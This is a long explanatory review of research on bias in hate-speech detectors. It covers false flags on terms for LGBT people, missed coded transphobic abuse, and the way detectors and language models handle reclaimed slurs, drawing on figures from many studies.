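Park, Shin and Fung (2018) ran that kind of comparison for words about men and women in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They trained three kinds of network on 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist, starting from either random word vectors or one of two pre-trained sets. The gap in false positive rates between sentences about women and sentences about men was larger with pre-trained vectors in all six comparisons, and in one network it about doubled, from 0.136 to 0.284. The networks were biased against sentences about women, which Park and colleagues attribute to sexist tweets that often mentioned women and a lack of harmless mentions.

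On another corpus of 60,000 tweets, the gaps were small whichever vectors the networks started from. This suggests that pre-trained vectors mostly amplify an imbalance already in the training corpus. Park and colleagues also tried vectors that other researchers had stripped of gender stereotypes, and the false positive gap grew slightly in all three networks. So prejudice in the vectors is probably not the main problem, and the similarity between vectors for related words may be enough to amplify the imbalance.

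Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, found that language models can also associate a label with a whole concept. If most reviews that mention food are positive, a model may rate a complaint about a "Thai steak" positive even if those words never appeared in training. Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on shoe reviews and measured how much mentioning colour biased it towards a positive rating. When they kept only the positive reviews among those that mentioned colour, the bias rose from 1.4 points to 15, but doing the same with film reviews that mentioned music lowered it from 12 points to 8. They didn't study hate speech, but a model could similarly score "bisexual" according to the label it associates with a concept such as sexual orientation.

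Comment length may also contribute. Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments tended to be shorter. Their test sentences were short, while the harmless comments containing "bisexual" may have been long discussions of an article. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the test sentences about Japanese people were just as short.

It isn't obvious that a model should ignore what it has learned about related words. *FATES Bias Analysis*, a notebook of measurements on Jigsaw's later Civil Comments corpus, counts 287 comments that refer to bisexual people. Of these, 21.6% are toxic, almost the same share as for comments that refer to transgender people. On that corpus, a guess based on related words would have been closer to the truth than the 3% from the Wikipedia comments. But it would still have raised the score of a harmless comment about bisexual people because of what people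 write about other groups.

### Why a model that can read context may not use it

Dixon and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of neighbouring words and so can in principle tell "a gay man" from "that's so gay". They acknowledge that such models can use context, but say that with too little data there is "no error signal" that would force the model to make these distinctions.

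The counts show how weak that signal is. If the model called every comment containing "gay" toxic, it would be wrong about the 271 harmless ones, or 0.2% of the corpus. The same rule for "transgender" would produce only 21 errors, about one comment in 6,000. Training adjusts the network to reduce its total error, and most of that error comes from the other 99.5% of comments. Learning to distinguish a self-description from an insult, a quotation or a question about an article would take many examples of each, but would barely reduce the total.

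A model can also use context and still get the wrong answer. If the toxic comments containing "gay" are mostly short and the harmless ones mostly long, a network could learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity only in short comments. That rule would work well on the training data but fail on "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues considered length important, so when they added harmless sentences to balance the corpus, they balanced each range of comment lengths separately. This narrowed the gaps between terms but did not close them, which supports the view that the uneven data was a cause.

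*FATES Bias Analysis* includes the toxicity scores that two versions of Jigsaw's model gave two-word phrases. The early version gave "respect homosexual" 0.83 and "murder american" 0.81. It gave "respect trans" only 0.25, so the word "respect" did not cause the high score. The later version gave "respect homosexual" 0.19 and "murder american" 0.84. The early model evidently gave more weight to the identity term than to the verb, though only the verb could make the phrase hostile or friendly.

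Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this kind of error. Developers usually hold back part of the corpus for testing, and those comments are uneven in the same way as the training data. Dixon and colleagues' test set had 31,866 comments. If identity terms were as common there as in the training corpus, about 160 comments would have contained "gay", about 70 of them harmless, and about six would have contained "transgender". A model that got all 70 harmless "gay" comments wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. According to Google, Jigsaw's model did well on its test data, and the team had checked that the human labels were accurate. Users still found false positives, which an uneven corpus can cause even when every label is correct.

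Classifiers can also learn to treat a sentence pattern as evidence of abuse. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, studied a corpus built by searching Twitter for the name of a group followed by a negative verb, as in "Gay people are contaminating our planet". Simple classifiers trained on it had F1 scores of 71 to 74 on tweets from the same corpus. F1 is a measure from 0 to 100 that combines missed abuse and wrongful flags. On more varied tweets, their scores fell by 15 to 21 points. Limiting the test to groups covered by the original corpus recovered only one to seven points, so most of the drop had another cause. Parent and colleagues attribute it to the sentence pattern. When they added some of the varied tweets to the training data, two of the three classifiers recovered to about 71.

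### Shortcuts in models that have already read a lot

A detector built on a pre-trained language model has an advantage over the network of Dixon and colleagues. The model has already learned from huge amounts of text, including many ordinary sentences about gay and transgender people. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples. The earlier training might be expected to protect the detector from crude associations.

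Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK* on BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used pre-trained models that they fine-tuned on about 269,000 comments from Civil Comments. A language model suggested surface patterns that might correlate with toxicity, and the researchers used statistical tests to keep those that did. A second model, GPT-4o, then rewrote comments to remove a pattern while changing as little else as possible, and they compared the scores before and after. Removing terms for sexual orientation lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by an average of 49 percentage points for BERT and 48 for RoBERTa. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67 and 66 points.

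The 49-point figure exaggerates the effect of the terms themselves. GPT-4o usually removed all the suspicious patterns in a comment at once, so a comment containing both "gay" and "idiot" lost both. Some of the comments were also actually abusive, and a detector should lower its score when the reference to gay people is removed from an attack on them. In a stricter test, Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern and left the others in place. Sexual orientation terms still affected BERT's scores, so they have some effect of their own, though probably a smaller one.

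Models don't always rely on an association in their training data. On a different task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, Ravuru and Srivastava found that neither of the two models they tested relied on the pattern most strongly linked to a label. RoBERTa, which had more extensive pre-training, also did not rely on three grammatical patterns that BERT used. The extra pre-training didn't help with toxic comments, where both models relied on all ten patterns tested, including six that contained identity terms. BERT classified 93% of the comments correctly, but when the comments were split by identity and label into 16 groups, its accuracy on the worst group was 59%, and RoBERTa's was 56%.

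BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and platforms now use much larger models. Jin and colleagues tested some newer models by filling 333 sentence templates with seven different groups and comparing each group's score with the median for the same template. HateBERT, ToxDect, Perspective and two sizes of Llama Guard 3 all scored sentences about gay people above the median and sentences about women or disabled people below it. ToxDect was the most biased, although its developers had tried to reduce this kind of bias. The Llama Guard model with eight billion parameters was less biased than the one with one billion.

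*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the texts a language model wrote, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged texts and judged 32% of them harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The imbalance was much greater for a model trained on data with toxic text filtered out. Of its flagged texts, 30.2% contained "gay". One explanation is that the filtered model wrote fewer real insults, so harmless mentions of gay people made up a larger share of the flagged texts.

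Fine-tuning can also teach a model associations broader than any single word or topic. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model trained on financial advice from Reddit, written mostly by people on the political right. The model's answers on unrelated subjects then shifted politically. The paper proposes blocking the new association while leaving the model's existing knowledge alone, because the model may need that knowledge for the task. The same caution applies to hate speech detection. A detector that could no longer recognise that a post is about gay people would stop wrongly flagging "I am a gay man", but it would also be worse at recognising attacks on gay people.

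## Under-flagging: when abuse of a group is rare or distinctive

A detector can also fail LGBT people by missing abuse of them. A detector trained on the invented corpus of 10,000 posts might miss attacks on group B because the corpus contained only six. Detectors might also miss attacks on a group because people attack it in unusual ways, in which case more examples would help only if they covered those ways. These two causes are hard to separate because a corpus with few attacks on a group also contains few of the words people use against it.

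### Accuracy by target group

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, trained BERT on about 41,000 short English texts and measured its accuracy separately for 15 target groups. The corpus comes from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). Twenty trained annotators wrote all of it, although Shah and colleagues attribute it to forum users. Over four rounds, the annotators tried to write texts that a detector would misclassify, and the researchers trained a new detector on the results before the next round. In the last three rounds, half the texts are rewrites that change as little as possible to turn a hateful text harmless or the reverse. The texts are therefore harder to classify than ordinary comments, and the number about each group doesn't show how much abuse that group receives online.

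The table gives results for eight of the 15 groups. Word overlap is the share of the most frequent words in attacks on a group that are also among the most frequent in the rest of the corpus.

| Target group | Training examples | Accuracy | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,652 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Black people | 1,580 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Transgender people | 640 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gay people | 580 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
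| South Asian people | 274 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Gay men | 217 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Black women | 144 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| East Asian people | 144 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

The model did best on South Asian people, who had 274 examples, and only moderately well on women, who had six times as many. Black women and East Asian people had the same number of examples, but the model's accuracy was 41% for one group and 74% for the other.

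### What the accuracy figures measure

Accuracy usually combines the two kinds of error. Suppose a test contains 50 hateful and 50 harmless posts about transgender people, and a detector classifies 75 of the 100 correctly. It may have missed 25 hateful posts and flagged no harmless ones, a false negative rate of 50%. Or it may have caught all the hateful posts and flagged 25 harmless ones, a false negative rate of 0%.

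The figures from Shah and colleagues probably measure only missed abuse. According to the notes published with the corpus, *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* (2021), annotators recorded a target group only for hateful texts, and harmless texts are marked "none". If Shah and colleagues used these labels to sort their test texts, every text in the transgender group was hateful, and accuracy is the share of them that the model caught. The false negative rates would then be 25% for transgender people, 33% for gay people and 57% for gay men. Shah and colleagues don't say this, and the inference assumes that the model only had to decide whether a text was hateful. If it also had to name the type of hate, some of its errors would be texts that it caught but put in the wrong category.

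If the inference is right, these figures don't measure over-flagging, because a detector that flagged every text would score 100% for every group. The 86% for South Asian people could mean that the model recognises abuse of them well, or that it flags most texts that mention them. The second is less likely because the rewritten texts include harmless sentences about the same groups, such as "It's wonderful having gay people round here".

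Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Shah and colleagues included any group with at least 25 test texts. If 30 texts were about gay men, the model caught 13, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 27% to 61%. The eight-point gap between transgender and gay people could easily be due to chance if the test had about 80 texts for each group, as the corpus's usual split suggests.

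Shah and colleagues repeated the test on HateXplain, where the model's accuracy for gay people was 76%, the highest of six groups. It was 54% for African people and 57% for Jewish people, for whom it had been much higher in the other corpus. So abuse of gay people isn't always harder to classify, although the two corpora differ so much in their texts and labels that they can only be compared loosely.

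### How well volume predicts accuracy

Across the 15 groups in Shah and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between number of training examples and accuracy is 0.36. This measure is 1 if ranking the groups by training examples gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposite.

With so few groups, a correlation of 0.36 is weak evidence. If volume had no connection with accuracy, a correlation at least this far from zero would still turn up about one time in five. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.7, so the data fit both no relationship and a fairly strong one. The correlation also falls to 0.08 without gay men and Black women, two groups with few examples and very low accuracy.

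These are also the two groups for which the amount of training data is hardest to define. The corpus has one label for gay people of both sexes and another for gay men, and the model presumably learned something about attacks on gay men from the 580 texts about gay people. Likewise, it was trained on more than 1,500 attacks each on women and on Black people, yet it caught fewer than half of the attacks on Black women. If a shortage of examples was the reason, it must have been a shortage of attacks on the specific group, and examples from the broader groups can't have helped much.

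The counts are also incomplete because annotators did not record targets in the first round, so 7,197 of the 22,262 hateful texts in the corpus have no target group. Some of these texts must attack transgender or gay people.

Shah and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is better evidence of cause than a comparison between groups. They trained the model with increasing numbers of texts about Black people and tested it on that group each time. Its accuracy improved, so the volume of training data clearly can matter. However, they did this for only one group, the one whose abuse shares the most words with the rest of the corpus.

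This doesn't conflict with the weak correlation. Suppose doubling a group's examples always raises accuracy for that group by five points, but some groups start at 40% and others at 75% because the abuse aimed at them is easier to recognise. Adding examples would help every group, but accuracy could still be higher for a group with 200 examples than for one with 1,500.

Wording might explain the different starting points. Shah and colleagues argue that detectors do worse on a group when the words people use against it are less common in the rest of the corpus. Word overlap has a rank correlation of 0.41 with accuracy, barely higher than volume does. But the two explanations are almost impossible to tell apart here, because word overlap and volume have a rank correlation of 0.92. Part of that correlation is probably an artefact, since chance heavily affects which words are most frequent when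 a group has few texts, and Hispanic people had only 57 training examples. Separating the two factors requires training a detector on plenty of data about one group and then testing it on another.

### Does abuse of one group teach a detector about another?

Yoder and colleagues ran this experiment with the four corpora they had pooled: Civil Comments, Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which contains posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They built a separate corpus for each of ten target groups, using equal numbers of hateful posts from the four sources so that differences between groups would not simply reflect differences between websites. Hateful posts made up 30% of every corpus. The harmless posts either concerned the same group or had no recorded target.

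Yoder and colleagues then trained a DistilBERT detector on 60% of each group's corpus and tested it on the remaining 40% and on the test posts for the other nine groups. The table gives the F1 scores that involve LGBTQ+ people, averaged over five training runs.

| Group | Training posts | Trained on this group, tested on LGBTQ+ people | Trained on LGBTQ+ people, tested on this group |
|---|---|---|---|
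| Women | 27,960 | 57.3 | 29.1 |
| Black people | 17,664 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 13,712 | 28.0 | 15.2 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 10,544 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| Asian people | 7,968 | 24.4 | 15.7 |
| Latinx people | 7,016 | 24.1 | 15.2 |
| Jews | 5,080 | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| White people | 2,328 | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Men | 1,832 | 45.5 | 32.4 |
| Christians | 1,816 | 25.4 | 27.8 |

The detector trained on abuse of LGBTQ+ people scored 72.4 on that kind of abuse and no more than 32.4 on any other. Among the other detectors, only those trained on abuse of women and men scored much above 28 on abuse of LGBTQ+ people.

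Detectors with F1 scores this low must miss a lot of abuse. A detector that flagged every post would have an F1 of 46 on these test sets, because it would catch all the hate and 30% of its flags would be right. In *Hating who?*, a blog post about the research, Yoder (2022) expects, for example, that a detector trained on a corpus consisting mostly of hate against Muslims would have trouble with hate against LGBTQ+ people. The corresponding F1 score in the table is 28.0. If at least 30% of that detector's flags were right, which is what flagging at random would achieve, it missed at least about 74% of the abuse.

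This is an extreme case, since most real corpora contain some abuse of most groups. It shows that when a corpus contains almost no abuse of a group, examples of abuse of other groups do little to help a detector, however many there are.

Corpus size doesn't explain the pattern. The detector trained on abuse of men had 1,832 training posts and scored 45.5 on LGBTQ+ people, while the one trained on abuse of Black people had almost ten times as many posts and scored 23.9. Yoder and colleagues also doubt that size had a large effect, because detectors trained on small corpora often did well on related groups. Size may still have mattered for the smallest corpora, since the detectors for men and Christians had the least data and the lowest scores on their own groups (47.2 and 52.1). Above that level, more data did not reliably help. The detector for Jews had the best own-group score, 79.9, with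 5,080 posts, while the detector for women scored 70.1 with 27,960. In the results from Shah and colleagues, women also had the most examples but only middling accuracy.

### The kind of identity matters more than social power

Yoder and colleagues considered two ways in which groups might resemble each other, by kind of identity (race or ethnicity, religion, or gender and sexuality) and by social power. They considered power because some theorists argue that hate speech against a dominant group, such as white people or men, is fundamentally different from hate speech against a marginalised one.

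Yoder and colleagues merged the groups into three large corpora to compare kinds of identity. A detector trained on racial and ethnic abuse scored 76.6 on that category and 73.7 on religious abuse, but only 41.8 on abuse related to gender and sexuality. One trained on religious abuse scored 78.5 on its own category and 30.2 on gender and sexuality. They suggest that racial and religious hate overlap because people often treat Muslims and Arabs as a single group, and attack Jews as both a religion and a race. A corpus rich in racist abuse would therefore help a detector find religious abuse but do little to help it find abuse of LGBT people.

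Social power made less difference. A detector trained on abuse of marginalised groups scored 72.8 on its own category and 61.3 on abuse of dominant groups. The second score was higher than the 57.9 achieved by a detector trained on abuse of dominant groups, although that detector had far less training data (7,952 posts, against 168,904). The comparison also favours transfer because both corpora contain all three kinds of identity, so a detector that has learned from abuse of women may do well on abuse of men.

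A second test avoids some of these problems. Yoder and colleagues removed the abuse of dominant groups from seven corpora and replaced it with other posts, keeping the size and the share of hate the same. If this abuse were different from other hate, removing it should have made the remaining hate easier to learn. Performance improved significantly in two of the seven corpora. But removing about equally common abuse of other groups also improved performance in two corpora, and worsened it in one. So the difference between abuse of dominant groups and abuse of marginalised groups is hard to detect in the wording, whatever its moral importance.

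Differences in vocabulary help to explain why transfer is poor. Besides names and slurs, the words most typical of each group's abuse, compared with the whole collection, included references to the Holocaust for Jews, "terrorist" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. A detector can't learn from antisemitic posts that a remark about bathrooms may be an attack on transgender people.

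Three features of the design limit what the results show about LGBT people. Yoder and colleagues treated LGBTQ+ people as a single group, so the results don't show whether learning from abuse of gay men would help a detector recognise abuse of transgender women. They also put posts that attack people for two identities into both groups' corpora. If they counted abuse of transgender women as abuse of women too, some of the apparent transfer from abuse of women to abuse of LGBTQ+ people comes from shared posts. They counted a comment from Civil Comments as hateful if its toxicity rating was at least 0.5, so some of the posts they treated as attacks on LGBTQ+ people may only mention them.

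### Coded abuse of transgender people

Transphobic abuse may be especially easy to miss because it often contains no insult. One example is misgendering, such as deliberately calling a transgender woman "he" or "a man". "He won the race again" is an ordinary sentence about a male athlete, but if the writer knows the athlete is a transgender woman, it denies that she is a woman. A detector given only that sentence has no information about who the athlete is, and training it on more examples of misgendering wouldn't supply that information.

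Other attacks sound like reasonable opinions. *Laugh Reacts to Law and Order*, the Australian Online Hate Prevention Institute's analysis of social media comments, found that people on X often appealed to "biological facts" or free speech to make the exclusion of transgender people sound principled. Abuse in that form uses much the same vocabulary as a policy debate.

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, studied dogwhistles, which sound innocent to most people but have a second, often hateful meaning for insiders. They compiled a glossary of 340, of which 73 are transphobic. Some are emoji, such as a cherry. One phrase is "sex-based rights", which they interpret as a claim that transgender people threaten the rights of other women. People who use these phrases may reject such readings, and the book chapter *Is Gender-Critical Speech Harmful Speech?*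 examines this dispute.

Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, what each expression meant, using 12 versions of the question. It gave the hidden meaning in 23% of its answers about transphobic terms, compared with 53% for racist terms and 74% for homophobic ones. The homophobic figure is based on only six terms, so it is weak evidence that anti-gay code is easier to recognise. The researchers suggest that GPT-3's training data contained less text from transphobic communities, that many of the expressions were recent, and that people often put them in screen names and profiles instead of posts. All three would make the terms rare in the training data, so rarity and distinctive wording probably both contributed to the low transphobic figure. Much larger models have since replaced GPT-3, and they may recognise many more of these expressions.

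Mendelsohn and colleagues also took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a published set of tests for detectors, and filled the blanks with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dogwhistle. Perspective scored the sentences with dogwhistles as less toxic on average than the others, whether the dogwhistles were transphobic, racist or antisemitic. The rest of each sentence was the same in every version, which suggests that Perspective relied on the name of the group to recognise the attack. A detector that overreacts to "transgender" in harmless posts may therefore miss abuse that leaves the word out.

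Lu and Jurgens (2022), in *The subtle language of exclusion*, tested Perspective on real tweets. They studied people often called trans-exclusionary radical feminists, a label some of them consider derogatory; many prefer "gender critical". They drew 580 tweets about gender and transgender people evenly from accounts on a blocklist that transgender women and activists had compiled, accounts on an opposing list of transgender people's supporters, and a random sample of other accounts. They labelled the tweets themselves and judged 34% to contain a transphobic argument, such as an objection to transgender women in women's sport or a definition of womanhood that excludes them.

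At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 43% of the transphobic tweets, and only 45% of the tweets it flagged were transphobic. Lowering the threshold would not have helped much, because Perspective scored a random transphobic tweet above a random other tweet only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The test set had only about 58 tweets, perhaps 20 of them transphobic, so these percentages are uncertain.

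RoBERTa, fine-tuned on about 460 of the labelled tweets, caught 70% of the transphobic ones. A simpler model that used only words and pairs of words caught 8%, so transphobic tweets probably differ from the others in how people combine ordinary words. A few hundred relevant examples seem to have helped RoBERTa a great deal, although the test tweets came from the same sample as the training tweets and may have resembled them closely.

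People who aren't transphobic also use this vocabulary, often to answer the same arguments. Lu and Jurgens trained a separate model to guess whether a tweet about transgender issues came from an account on the activists' blocklist. It correctly identified 92% of the tweets from blocklisted accounts, but it also mistook about 45% of the tweets from other accounts for blocklisted ones. Those other accounts included transgender people and their supporters. A detector that learned to treat this vocabulary as abuse would miss less transphobia, but it could also flag replies from the people under attack.

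## Reclaimed slurs and in-group language

Members of a group reclaim a slur when they use a word that others have aimed at them to express pride or fellowship. A detector trained on a corpus collected by searching for slurs can learn to treat these words as some of the clearest signs of abuse. Such a corpus may contain plenty of posts about gay people but very few in which gay people use a slur about themselves.

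### Pride and insular reclamation

In *Pride and Prejudiced*, Jeshion (2020) distinguishes two main forms of reclamation. In one, pride reclamation, people use a slur openly to show pride in belonging to the group, and they present it to everyone as a suitable name for the group. The standard example is "queer", which activists took up in the 1980s and early 1990s, when it was a common and hurtful slur (Jusińska, 2021, *Slur Reclamation*). A flyer handed out at New York's 1990 pride parade urged people to reclaim the word as a form of resistance. Today outsiders can use it too, for instance in the names of university courses.

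In insular reclamation, members of a group use a slur among themselves to express fellowship in the face of hostility, and do not invite outsiders to use it. Jeshion's example is the n-word. Many gay men similarly use the best-known English slur against them, which researchers abbreviate as the f-word.

A reclaimed slur usually keeps its old meaning alongside the new one, sometimes for decades. About half of the Wikipedia comments containing "queer" in Jigsaw's 2017 experiment were toxic.

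The two forms of reclamation pose different problems for a detector. Once pride reclamation has succeeded, the word works much like an identity term, so training a detector on more examples of harmless use should teach it that the word is often harmless, whoever writes it. After insular reclamation, whether the word is friendly still depends largely on who is speaking to whom.

### What the text leaves out

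Jusińska discusses an example from the philosopher Claudia Bianchi. Two gay friends, Al and Bob, are talking about a new colleague, Tom, and Al says he is sure that Tom is a [f-word]. Bianchi argues that Al echoes the homophobe's word to mock the attitude behind it, while sincerely asserting that Tom is gay. Bob understands this because he knows Al. A homophobic colleague could say the same sentence with contempt, and the two would be identical in writing.

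Suppose that 100 posts have the same text, "look at this [f-word] here", under a photograph of a man. His gay friends wrote 40 of them, and strangers mocking him wrote 60. A detector that uses only the text has to give all 100 the same score, so it either wrongly flags the 40 friendly posts or misses the 60 hostile ones. Adding friendly examples to the training data until they outnumbered the hostile ones would lower the score, but the detector would then miss the hostile posts.

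Some posts contain clues about whether the writer belongs to the group a slur refers to. In one post collected for *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024), the writer jokes that not all [slur]s can code and that "some of us are actually really dumb". The word "us" suggests that the writer belongs to the group. A detector can learn to use such clues if its training data contains enough of them, so a wider range of examples could help with posts like this.

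Reclaimed uses are hard to find even for researchers who look for them. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, assembled 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English for a competition on detecting reclamation. They searched for terms related to homosexuality, and then for words such as "pride" and "rainbow" that tend to accompany reclaimed uses. Annotators judged that only 19% of the Italian posts, 15% of the Spanish posts and 9% of the English posts (147 of 1,711) contained a reclaimed use. Many of the others simply mentioned transgender people and were not hateful.

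The best English system in the competition had an average F1 score of 0.64 over the two classes, where 1 is perfect. A system that never recognised a reclaimed use would have scored about 0.48. The best Italian system scored 0.90, partly because some Italian words strongly indicated the correct label. For example, all 32 test posts containing a playful misspelling of a common anti-gay slur were reclaimed uses, so a detector could label them correctly by learning that spelling, without learning anything about how people reclaim the slur in its usual spelling.

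### Slurs in posts by gender-queer people

Dorn and colleagues tested how detectors handle slurs in the language of gender-queer people, a term they use for transgender and non-binary people. From three million tweets by about 3,000 users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, they picked those that seemed to use a slur without hostility but that Detoxify rated highly toxic. They removed the slur from each to make 109 templates, then inserted each of eight slurs into every template.

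Six gender-queer annotators, two for each text, judged whether the text would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur names, and if the author did not. They judged 15.5% of the texts harmful from an insider and 82.4% harmful from an outsider. Some of this gap follows from the definition of harm they used. It listed nine ways an outsider's post could be harmful, including using a slur pejoratively, but only two that applied to everyone: making someone reasonably fear injury, and defending an oppressive system.

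Dorn and colleagues then tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models from 2023 or earlier. GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the texts that were harmful when written by an insider, but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful, compared with 15.5% if it had flagged every text. These figures imply that it flagged about 80% of the harmless texts.

The models were much worse than the annotators at judging harm independently of which slur was used. When the models received only the text and the definition of harm, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in their scores, compared with at most 5% for the annotators.

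The main result is that no model had an F1 score above 0.24 on the 464 texts whose wording, according to the annotators, showed that a member of the group had written them. The published figures imply that only 15 of these texts were harmful, which makes a high F1 score very difficult to achieve. The false positive rate, which can be estimated from the same figures, is more informative.

| Model | Harmful texts caught, of 15 | Harmless texts flagged, of 449 (approximate) | False positive rate |
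|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 250 | 56% |
| Llama 2 | 13 | 210 | 47% |
| Detoxify | 9 | 200 | 45% |
| Mistral | 11 | 120 | 27% |
| Perspective | 7 | 85 | 19% |
| Mistral, told about the author and given worked examples | 5 | 21 | 5% |

The version of Mistral in the last row has the best F1 score, 0.24. It flagged few harmless texts, but it also missed two thirds of the harmful ones. Detoxify's high rate is unsurprising because the researchers chose the original tweets for their high Detoxify scores. This selection probably also raised the rates of models that make similar mistakes.

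On the full set of texts, GPT-3.5's F1 score for insiders' posts rose from about 0.30 to 0.39 when the prompt said that an insider had written the post, while Llama 2's stayed at about 0.30. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised the scores to 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for Llama 2. Even then, most of the texts that each model flagged were harmless.

### Community members disagree with one another

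Having members of the group label the data avoids relying on outsiders' stereotypes. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested how far this solves the problem. Their corpus, IYKYK ("if you know, you know"), has 300 posts, with 100 each for the f-word, the n-word and the b-word. They recruited annotators from the communities that use these slurs, mostly through networks of AI researchers such as Queer in AI. Six people labelled each f-word post.

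The annotators recorded what kind of reclamation they saw, if any, whether the use was derogatory and whom it was aimed at. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if its author was an insider, and if its author was an outsider. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from random labelling. Researchers usually consider 0.8 high. The average alpha over the seven questions was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

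For the f-word, agreement was highest on whether the use was derogatory, at 0.27, and only 0.07 on the type of reclamation. Of the 594 answers to the question about type, 242 were "insular", 52 were "pride" and 300 were "neither".

The annotators' decisions depended partly on who wrote the post. They wanted the model to report a post containing the f-word in 56% of their answers if an outsider had written it, and in 29% if an insider had. A platform that protected every insider's use of the word would therefore go against 29% of the judgments about insiders, and one that removed every outsider's use would go against 44% of those about outsiders.

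Some disagreement came from the posts themselves, several of which used the word in its British sense of "cigarette". According to Chance and Chang's later audit, 32 of the 100 f-word posts came from the corpus of Vidgen and colleagues, whose annotators invented texts to fool a detector. Those posts had no real conversation around them that could clarify their meaning.

One transgender participant interviewed by Chance and colleagues did not reclaim the f-word and thought of it as belonging more to cisgender (non-transgender) gay men. By that standard, an LGBT person can be an outsider to the group that reclaims a slur, so a single "in-group" label for all LGBT people would be misleading.

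Agreement was much higher in the study by Dorn and colleagues, where the annotators matched on 77% of judgments. Cohen's kappa, another measure that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. But Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators a detailed definition, while Chance and colleagues asked what each person would want and gave no training. A definition can make labels more consistent without reducing disagreement within the community.

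### Perspective's scores and the assumed author

Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's "identity attack" score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. If four of six annotators would report a post and Perspective scored it 0.9, the gap would be about 0.23. They calculated the gaps separately for insiders' and outsiders' posts, although Perspective gives a text the same score whoever wrote it.

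| Slur | Average gap if the author is an outsider | Average gap if the author is an insider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| b-word | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| f-word | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| All three | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Chance and colleagues conclude that Perspective tends to treat authors as outsiders. In these averages, the n-word accounts for the whole difference. Scores for the f-word are almost equally far from the judgments about insiders and outsiders, and scores for the b-word are closer to the judgments about insiders.

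A different calculation, based on the annotators' majority verdict, gave gaps for the f-word of 0.69 for insiders and 0.30 for outsiders. So whether Perspective treats users of the f-word as outsiders depends on how the answers are combined. With six annotators, one changed answer moves the share for a post by 17 percentage points. The comparison also treats Perspective's scores as accurate probabilities, which is doubtful given how Jigsaw normalised them.

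Perspective scored two posts far higher than the share of annotators who would report them if an insider had written them. The gap was 0.70 for a remark that smoking 20 cigarettes at once is insane, which used the British slang word for cigarettes, and 0.72 for an exuberant post that repeated "gay" eight times and added playful versions of the slur.

### Do language models do better?

Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to test eight newer systems in 2026, with Perspective as a baseline. Four were general-purpose language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a chat model trained on the WildChat collection of conversations. The other four were built for moderation: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. Each classified slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, and Chance and Chang compared the results with the annotators' majority view.

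Across the three slurs, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, so some systems agreed with the annotators less often than chance would predict. Purpose-built moderation models were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones. Agreement on the f-word was slightly above chance for some model families and below chance for others, and much lower than on the b-word. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and the n-word at especially high rates, almost always as hate.

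These figures are low partly because the models were compared with labels that the annotators themselves disagreed on. Even when Chance and colleagues counted pride and insular reclamation as one category, agreement among annotators on the f-word was only 0.10. The majority label from six people is more stable than one person's label, but a model can't match it closely if six other people might have chosen a different one.

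WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so it would have flagged almost any post with a slur, however annotators had labelled it.

WildGuard is designed to judge requests to chatbots, and it labels them only as harmful or not. Chance and Chang counted a "harmful" label as a judgment of "derogatory", and did the same when Llama Guard 3 marked a post unsafe. A model could therefore flag a post for sexual content or violence and be counted as having misread the slur, although this happened in only a few cases for Llama Guard 3.

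All eight systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the audit provides little evidence about the best models available when it was published. Its findings are still relevant to platforms that use older systems, which are cheap and easy to install.

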